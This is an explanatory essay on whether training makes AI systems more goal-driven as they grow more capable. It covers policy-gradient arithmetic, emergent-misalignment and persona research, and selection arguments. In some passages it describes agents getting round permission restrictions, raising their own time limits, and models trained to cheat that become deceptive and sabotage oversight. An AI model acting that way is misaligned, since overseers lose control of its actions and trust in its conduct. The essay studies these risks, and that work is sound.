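Here a is what the model did, such as the commands and code it produced, and π(a) is the probability that it would do that with its current weights. The gradient, ∇ log π(a), has one entry for each weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight changes log π(a). Moving the weights along the gradient therefore makes a more likely. R is the reward, for example 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The baseline b is the reward the model usually gets on such a task, so R − b is positive when the attempt goes better than usual and negative when it goes worse. α sets the step size.

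The rule comes from trying to raise the average reward, Σ π(a) R(a), summed over everything the model might do. The gradient of this is Σ R(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇ log π(a) is the same as ∇π(a) / π(a), it is also equal to

Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a)

This is the average of R ∇ log π(a) over the model's attempts, so developers can estimate it by letting the model try many times. The baseline makes the estimates less noisy. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

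A long attempt contains thousands of tokens, and log π(a) is the sum of their log-probabilities. The procedure multiplies the whole sum by R − b, so if the tests pass, every step in the attempt becomes more likely, including the clever idea, the second try after the first one failed and any pointless detours. Over many attempts, the updates to the detours tend to cancel out, because detours are no more common in successes than in failures. The steps that helped become more likely overall, whether they helped through skill or through persistence, because the rule has no separate term for either.

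A toy model shows how persistence and skill can strengthen each other. Suppose an agent's first attempt to fix a bug always fails. It tries again with probability p, its persistence, and the second attempt works with probability s, its skill. The average reward is then p × s. If each probability is a logistic function of its own weight, the average training update to the persistence weight is proportional to s p (1 − p), and the average update to the skill weight is proportional to p s (1 − s).

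With p at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the push on persistence is 0.08 and the push on skill is 0.05. If p rises to 0.8, the push on skill becomes 0.2, four times as strong, because the agent practises second tries four times as often. If s rises to 0.9 instead, the push on persistence becomes 0.144, because second tries succeed more often. Skill and persistence therefore rise together even though each has its own weight. In a real model they share weights, so training one can also change the other directly.

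The product p × s has the same form as Sohl-Dickstein's effective capability, which is total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that an entity applies coherently. One commenter on his survey argued that developers train for effective capability, not just intelligence, because incoherent systems would struggle to compete in the marketplace.

Developers can weaken the link between capability and goal pursuit. If they subtract a penalty c for the computing time of each second try, the average reward becomes p (s − c), and training makes the agent give up more often whenever s is less than c. They can also reward the agent for stopping to ask a person.

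Without such measures, capability and goal pursuit may be impossible to tell apart in practice. Suppose a coding agent needs a missing library, has no permission to install it, and gets no reward for reporting the problem and stopping. It searches the machine, finds an old copy in another folder, loads it and passes the tests. This takes capability, because the agent has to know how programmers organise software, and goal pursuit, because it has to keep looking after a refusal. The same commands show both traits, and the training update makes all of those commands more likely. If someone had withheld the permission on purpose, training would also make the agent more likely to get around restrictions, because a check that only runs the tests would give it the same reward.

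### How much of the training is prediction

Barak accepted that developers could use reinforcement learning to turn a predictor into an agent, but he argued in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* that the predictor would still make up most of the agent. In the discussion, he gave the example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, in which the predictor would account for 99.9 per cent of the computation. He wrote that a model that needs trillions of training steps can't take an action and wait for a reward at every one. If capability grows with computation, nearly all of the agent's capability must then come from a part that has no goals. Many agents could share that part, so he expected many competing agents rather than a single dominant one. He added that this might be no safer.

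Kokotajlo replied that the main practical ways of getting either intelligence or agency produce both. He said that training a network on varied, difficult tasks makes it agentic and also leads it to represent the world well. He agreed that prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but said that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent and that competition gives companies a reason to do so.

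The figure of 99.9 per cent is out of date for at least one product. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model. Digital Applied concludes that leading AI companies do the same, but one company that specialises in programming, where checks are easy to automate, is weak evidence for that. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind and Meta train their models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, but this describes one supplier's work, not the computation used in training.

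Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining and at 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a model that spent equal chip time on each stage would do only a third of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin, and reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Nobody outside the companies can therefore give a reliable current replacement for Barak's figure.

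A better test is to compare models that are equally good at prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that the pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures, which use Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

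| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The two reasoning models predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

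These comparisons weaken Barak's inference from computation to capability. Most of the gain in this period came after pretraining, regardless of how the computation was divided. Part of the gain may come from letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation at the time of use. But developers trained models to do this well, and Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly raises capability without lowering the loss.

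The balance has since shifted back somewhat towards pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He doubts, but doesn't rule out, Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

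Pachocki still defends a view close to Barak's. In OpenAI's account, developers create the capability by training a predictor and then use methods such as reinforcement learning to draw it out. The policy-gradient rule partly supports this view, because it can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the pretrained model gets each step right a fifth of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to four fifths per step, it will succeed about once in nine attempts. Whether one says the training drew out an ability or created one, the model can now finish a task that was practically out of reach, because developers rewarded it for finishing tasks.

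Prediction also supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. Training on a 10,000-token passage corrects the model's predictions 10,000 times, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length that ends in a pass or a fail yields at most one bit. This is consistent with Karpathy's claim that most of what shapes a model comes from human text, even where reinforcement learning uses much of the computation.

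Barak was right that one predictor can serve as the basis for many different agents, as GPT-4o did, and that the agents depend on it. He was wrong to expect later training to stay a thin layer on top. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) even think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. The evidence favours Kokotajlo on capability, since training on tasks has clearly raised it, but it doesn't show how much goal pursuit has also risen. Researchers have to measure that separately.

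### What training does not select for

The engineer Eric Drexler defends the third premise in *The Resource Frame* (2026) by comparing what evolution and AI developers select, rather than by appealing to shares of computation. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. Developers select weights, model designs, training methods and data for how well the results perform, not for a system's own persistence. They can switch a model off and start it again later, and even a failed version provides information that improves the next one.

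Drexler therefore expects AI systems to show what he calls responsive agency, applying their intelligence to a task when somebody assigns one. He compares them to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing rather than to survive in the wild. He worries mainly that companies will produce systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms do.

Drexler uses "persistence" to mean that a system continues to exist, whereas in the toy model it meant carrying on with a task. Training can strengthen task persistence even if Drexler is right about survival. He would be wrong about survival if agents protected themselves during training and tended to get more reward when they did, because the policy-gradient rule directly strengthens an action only under those conditions. If nothing in training threatens to stop an agent, or the agent can do nothing about it, training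 can't directly reinforce self-protection.

But suppose a time limit cuts off three in ten attempts before they are finished, and the agent can raise the limit with one command. Attempts that include the command will earn more reward on average, so training will make the command more common. The agent then keeps itself running for the sake of the task, like Russell's coffee robot. Drexler allows for this in a footnote, where he writes that reinforcement learning can produce "contingent agency", which depends on particular conditions and design choices, so developers can address it through training and design.

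In the same footnote he warns against assuming that a model wants its reward. He argues that a system trained to win a game need not want to play often, or at all. This also fits the rule, because R is part of the training procedure and disappears when training ends, while the habits it strengthened stay in the weights. Training with a reward does not automatically give a model a drive to seek it, like an animal's drive to seek sweetness.

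Drexler is less convincing about the burden of proof. He argues that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only one way of building capable systems that avoids this. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks danger is inevitable, but it is weak as a forecast, because companies may not choose the safe design even if one exists. LeCun's example of orangutans has the same gap.

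### Whether hard problems need tenacity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect companies to choose tenacious systems because hard problems require them. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist when it hits obstacles. They answer "possibly", since a simple drug might work. They think a cure for ageing would need a far more dogged system, and that companies will make their systems more driven as they push for more skill.

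The longer the tasks on which developers train a model, the more strongly they reward it for not giving up. If a task contains n obstacles and an agent carries on past each with probability p, its chance of finishing is at most pⁿ. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this maximum by a tenth when there is one obstacle, but from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent when there are 50.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to prehistoric people who doggedly pursued better axes and popular friends, and to the tenacious individuals and institutions behind modern science. This evidence has the same weaknesses as all evidence from evolved minds, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. They also don't claim that a tenacious machine must feel determined. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, pursued its goal without drive or any passion for the game.

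However, a system can be tenacious even if the model inside it isn't. A short program can prompt a model again every time it stops, much as an examiner prompts patients with auto-activation deficit, who can't prompt themselves. Drexler proposes a more elaborate system in which some models draw up plans, people choose among the plans, other models carry out limited tasks, and still others check the results. Organisations already work like this. A research institute can pursue a cure for decades even though most of its staff work ordinary hours.

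Such arrangements address Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that hard problems need tenacity, but they slow the work. If a person takes an hour to approve each step past an obstacle, a task with 50 obstacles takes 50 hours longer. A company can avoid this delay by training the model to continue without approval, and the advantage of doing so creates the kind of competitive pressure Kokotajlo had in mind.

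Persisting at assigned tasks is also different from having one's own priorities. In another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, so it favoured simple devices, such as genes that make people genuine friends rather than genes for every way of seeming friendly. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts each of a model's weights directly and can store a vast number of specific patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI won't acquire human friendship and honesty. But by the same reasoning, a model might learn thousands of separate habits, such as rerunning a failed test or looking for another proof, without acquiring any general drive to persist.

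According to Patel, however, the companies are betting that training on many kinds of task will produce skills that carry over to new ones, since no developer can anticipate every task. The same updates also strengthen persistence, so if the skills carry over, persistence probably will too.

If companies all train their models on long tasks, the models they release will resemble animals in that none will lack persistence, since few customers would want an agent that gave up easily. A correlation between capability and persistence across released models could then be hard to interpret because the range is narrow, as it is in human data. But developers can save a copy of the model at each stage of training, including the pretrained version, which has never been rewarded for finishing a task. They can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, much as biologists compare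 the same mouse with and without dopamine.

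## Whether AI systems take over human trait links from human text

A newly pretrained model has never earned a reward, but it has learned to predict an enormous amount of writing by and about people who want things. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler describes a "mimicry channel" through which models learn to imitate the thinking of beings that value their own survival, pursue power and work towards distant goals. The imitation can surface when the context calls for it. Karpathy thinks of language models as the first intelligence that isn't an animal's, but he similarly concedes that they are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from what humans have made.

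AI systems could learn these trait correlations from text without sharing human evolutionary history. If clever people tend to be curious, for whatever reason, writers will often describe them that way, and a model can predict that writing better if it treats one trait as a sign of the other.

### Guessing the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, describes how this might work. In its example, a story completed by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been seeking it for months, and David protects his own ambitions by writing a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what someone like him would do about it.

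On their account, which they don't claim to have originated, pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each answer that developers train the model to give is evidence about the Assistant's character, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to give it.

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest programmer rather than a malicious one. Honest programmers leave a security hole in 5 per cent of their programs and malicious ones in 50 per cent, so each program with a hole multiplies the odds of malice by ten. The probability of malice is 9 per cent after one such program, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Training doesn't literally apply this formula, but the example shows why a lesson learned from code might spread to other topics, since a malicious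 programmer would presumably also be malicious when asked for medical advice.

The same reasoning applies to harmless cases. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means AI behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest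 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. By this measure, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 they had registered in advance. The 6 per cent figure better indicates how far the change spread.

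Control models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and it largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. That fits the guessing account, since an honest teacher would also write flawed code for a class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice in eight other areas, from health to car maintenance. Training on good advice in the same areas did not cause it. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit banknotes.

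Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and can't describe bad character, so they suspect that the training draws on a representation of it that the model already has.

Researchers looked for what controls misalignment in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

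Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after training on good advice. Most of the features that caused misalignment concerned pursuing power and control, and treating ethics as an obstacle. The researchers searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found villains, domination and manipulation. So in these models careless advice, malice and a wish for control do seem to occur together, in a combination that resembles a stock character.

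The same team fine-tuned models on the human-written pages themselves, rewritten as answers to questions, and got hardly any coherent misalignment. When they instead fine-tuned models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those pages, up to 10.4 per cent of a model's replies were misaligned, against 4 per cent for a control based on random pages. One explanation they offer is that the model already contains a villainous character, which fine-tuning links to the Assistant.

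### Doubts about the numbers and the explanation

The exact misalignment rates are less reliable than the contrasts between them. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, and found 5.9 per cent misaligned answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological themes. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on anything strange.

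The result of the educational-code control has also failed to replicate once. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Betley's data, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original order. Nadaf found the expected difference only in the direction of the first training step.

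*Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends a simpler explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this when they repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Models trained this way gave more extreme answers when they filled in questionnaires in character, and their answers varied more from one attempt to the next. This damage could occur alongside the selection of a bad character, and the paper presents it as one aspect of emergent misalignment.

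Nadaf's other experiments favour the account based on characters. Before any fine-tuning, he found a pattern in the Qwen model that distinguishes reckless speakers from cautious ones and is largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to none, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention was not very selective.

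The experiments are good evidence that training a model on one trait can change others, and that pretraining strongly affects which ones change. But they varied the Assistant's honesty and carefulness, not its intelligence, so they do not test whether making it more intelligent would also give it more drive.

### What people measure and what people write about

A model learns from what people write, and the links between traits in text may differ from those psychologists measure. Fiction probably links intelligence with ambition more closely than surveys do, although nobody seems to have measured this. Thrillers, for example, often feature brilliant villains who want to rule the world. News and biography may err in the other direction, because among famous people the two traits can look opposed even if they are unrelated in the general population.

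Suppose 10 per cent of very clever people are very ambitious, but 50 per cent of very clever characters in novels are. A model that predicts well will use the higher figure when it continues a novel and the lower one when it continues a survey report. It can learn both, so the important question is which one shapes the Assistant.

The Assistant is also an AI, and human text includes writing about AIs. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 that mentioned not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, a common example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that later training rewarded this goal, so it presumably came from text. The prompt practically demanded a secret goal, so the example doesn't show that the model had one, but it does show that the model can draw on what people write about clever machines when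 it plays one.

This suggests how a link between intelligence and ambition could reach AI. Developers train the Assistant to solve research problems, and in most writing, people who can do that are brilliant. If brilliant characters also tend to want power, training for skill would make the Assistant more like a character who wants power, even if training never rewarded seeking it. The effect would depend on the stories in the training data, which developers can change. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems. LeCun's example of a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job would be a suitable model for their characters.

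The associations may be hard to separate once a model has them. According to *PERSONA* (2026), one model's internal patterns for "nervous" and "careless" resemble each other, probably because anxious characters in text are often distracted or clumsy. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing such overlapping patterns apart made them much less effective at changing the model's behaviour.

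### Real and simulated respondents

Social scientists now ask models to play survey respondents because this is cheaper than surveying people. Their checks on this method also show whether a model links traits as real people do.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the answers of 816 people in China to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had them predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. Every model tested produced stronger correlations than the human data. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pattern of correlations was very close to the human one (R² = 0.92), but the correlations were about 1.42 times as strong. At that rate, the human correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and openness would become about 0.28.

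They attribute the exaggeration to measurement error in the human answers, which lowers the observed correlations, and the arithmetic makes this plausible:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

If both scales have a reliability of 0.7, the correlation in people's answers is only 0.7 times the true correlation. Simulated people who answer without random error would show the full correlation, which is 1.43 times as large as the one in the survey. On this reading, the model's correlation is closer than the survey's to the true correlation in people.

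That can't be the whole explanation for political opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and had the models answer as those people. The table gives results for one of their three American surveys, as multiples of the figure for real respondents.

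| Model | Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | Share of differences that party explains | Spread of opinion within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

Noise alone could explain a factor of 4.65 only if real people's answers had a reliability of about 0.2, which means their replies one day would hardly predict their replies the next week. Bang and colleagues note that people mostly give the same answer when asked twice. The simulated public behaves more like a population of party loyalists, and the most advanced of the three models differed most from real people.

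Part of the reason is that the model has so little information about each person. Real people with the same age, party and education still differ, but a model given only those details tends to produce typical answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the average answer predicted for someone with their profile, while simulated answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini). The simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individuals they were supposed to represent. Bang and colleagues got much closer to human correlations by giving each simulated person stable quirks, such as a view on one issue that departs from the party line.

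Stereotypes are another possible cause. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a real association for the wrong reason, by drawing on what outsiders write about a group. It recommends treating correlations that are cleaner than human ones as a failure. The exaggeration is also uneven. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that more than half of the items in a personality questionnaire related to the underlying traits differently in simulated and real people, often more strongly in the simulated ones. In one task, respondents simulated with Qwen 2.5 Max linked higher risk with higher benefit, whereas people who think something is risky usually think it less beneficial.

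None of these studies compared intelligence with ambition. They suggest that a model would learn an exaggerated version of whatever link its text contains, but they examined how models play people. A model can predict exactly how ambition varies across 816 people while its Assistant has one fixed level of ambition. These studies therefore show what a model has learned about trait links, and the fine-tuning experiments are better evidence about whether those links affect the Assistant.

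### Whether imitated drives are easier to change

Drexler accepts that imitation can produce problematic human-like behaviour, but he thinks such behaviour is less serious than a drive that evolution built in. In *The Resource Frame*, he describes learned patterns as "contextual and modifiable in ways that foundational drives aren't".

Much of the evidence suggests that traits AI models acquire in training are easier to change than human drives such as hunger. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which almost none of its answers were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues reduced one model's rate of misalignment from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent by amplifying a single feature associated with polite uncertainty. Models also don't become broadly misaligned if the requests in the training data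 explicitly ask for insecure code. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that a personality described in the prompt consistently overrides one that researchers try to induce by adjusting the model's internal activity.

However, some of these repairs may hide a trait without removing it. Wang and colleagues also retrained their misaligned model on good health advice. This nearly eliminated its misaligned answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. Nadaf tried to remove the misaligned disposition by editing a model's weights after fine-tuning. All three of his methods failed, and with the most precise one, the pattern re-formed almost completely inside the part he had cleared. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can have a bad character that stays inactive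 until a particular prompt triggers it. If so, knowing that a trait is "contextual" gives limited reassurance, because developers can't test every context.

Traits can also spread between models in ways that a reader of the training data would not notice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned too, and filtering out stories about villains would not have prevented it.

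The traits that developers want are modifiable too. If training on 6,000 bad programs can undo a helpful character, that character isn't deeply rooted either. *PERSONA* gives some evidence that it is more stable than that, since traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to induce even with strong attempts.

Drexler's comparison also leaves out the effect of rewarding a model for behaviour it has imitated. By imitating human text, a model learns many behaviours that reinforcement learning can strengthen. If it sometimes responds to an obstacle as a ruthless character in a novel would, and the attempt passes the tests, training makes that response more common. The model could then come to respond that way even without the context that first prompted it. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks.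 The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the feature that responds to morally questionable characters was more active in it.

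## Whether AI systems face selection like that on animals

Training changes the behaviour of one model. People then decide which models to release, copy, build on or abandon, and over many versions those decisions could favour traits that no developer intended. If this worked like natural selection, AI systems might acquire drives for the same reasons that animals did, and data on animals would be much better evidence about AI.

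### Competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will face selection like that on animals. He holds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries may make selection a dominant force in AI development. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends it. For example, male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals can mate with the lioness sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would die out.

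Selection of this kind needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ. AI agents could differ in their goals, their planning ability and their picture of the world.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models and reuse designs and data, and agents can imitate other agents.
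- Differential success: some variants spread faster. Customers adopt the more useful agents, and rival companies copy them.

None of these conditions mentions DNA. Neither does the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites and which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of an individual's copies or successors, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and the other term measures how the trait changes between original and copy.

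Suppose that half of all AI agents get round restrictions (z = 1) and half stop and ask (z = 0). Companies make an average of 1.5 copies of each agent that gets round restrictions and one copy of each agent that asks. The covariance term is 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.1, so the share that gets round restrictions rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round, and to about 98 per cent after ten. If developers also retrain a fifth of the copies of agents that get round restrictions to ask in every round, the second term is −0.12 in the first round. The share then falls from 50 to 48 per cent in that round and eventually settles at 40 per cent. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to retrain at least a third of these copies in every round.

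The example assumes that agents that evade restrictions spread faster. Hendrycks expects this because such agents have more options. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do whatever a law-abiding agent does, and can also break the law when that helps it. He thinks companies that refuse to use such agents will lose to companies that accept them, so a few careful developers would not be enough to prevent this. He also expects successful agents to seek power and protect themselves, since both help them reach their goals. Millions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

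His definition of selfishness is very broad, however. He says an AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly, even without intending to. Any product that displaces something else could be selfish in that sense. Whether selection would also produce something like an animal's drive to survive depends on what makes an AI system spread.

### The reply from domestication

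In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They discuss only selection, not the argument that a system might protect itself to reach some other goal, as Russell's coffee robot does.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, individuals copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, small variations are common, and success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without mutating. Empires are also marginal because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce.

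AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow one another's ideas, so an AI system can descend from several lineages, much like bacteria that exchange genes. Engineers make larger changes than evolution usually does. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which variants to try and which to keep.

That last difference does not affect the Price equation. Its covariance term is the same whether foxes with a certain trait have more cubs because they escape wolves or because a farmer mates them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on this generality to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree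 that it doesn't affect whether the three conditions are met, but argue that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

They think domestication is the closer comparison. People control the reproduction of domestic animals, and have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating. AI systems are in a similar position, because OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. But domestication can also produce dangerous traits. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

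One objection is that a clever AI system might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that was already selfish would have a reason to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding. They don't rule out that deceptive AI could arise in other ways.

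They also doubt that fierce competition favours ruthless products. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft, and that its makers understand it less well.

The airline comparison works best when customers hear about the harm and suffer from it themselves, as passengers do with crashes. But a firm whose AI agent wins contracts by quietly breaking rules may never find out, or may not mind because the harm falls on other people. Guided selection then favours the trait, even though nobody set out to breed it.

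### How far breeding can pull traits apart

Breeding also provides experiments on whether selectors can change one trait without changing others. Suppose two traits are equally heritable. In SDs per generation, the expected changes are

change in the chosen trait = i h²

change in the other trait = i h² r

where h² is heritability, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and i is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If a breeder keeps the best fifth of the animals, i is about 1.4. With a heritability of 0.4 and a genetic correlation of only 0.2, the chosen trait rises by 0.56 SDs per generation and the other by 0.11. Over ten generations, if nothing else changes, that adds up to 5.6 and 1.1 SDs. Strong selection can therefore turn a weak link into a large side effect.

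A breeder selecting for one trait can keep a correlated trait from changing by also selecting to hold it steady. If the traits correlate as strongly in the animals as in their genes, this reduces progress on the first trait by 2 per cent when the correlation is 0.2 and by 56 per cent when it is 0.9. The breeder must also be able to measure the second trait.

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for their reaction to people. According to Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, testers offered each cub food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated this monthly until the cub was six or seven months old. The researchers bred only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in friendliness would come mostly from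 genes. They also bred a separate line for aggression and kept an unselected population.

After ten generations, 18 per cent of the cubs in the tame line were in the friendliest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. After twenty generations, 35 per cent were.

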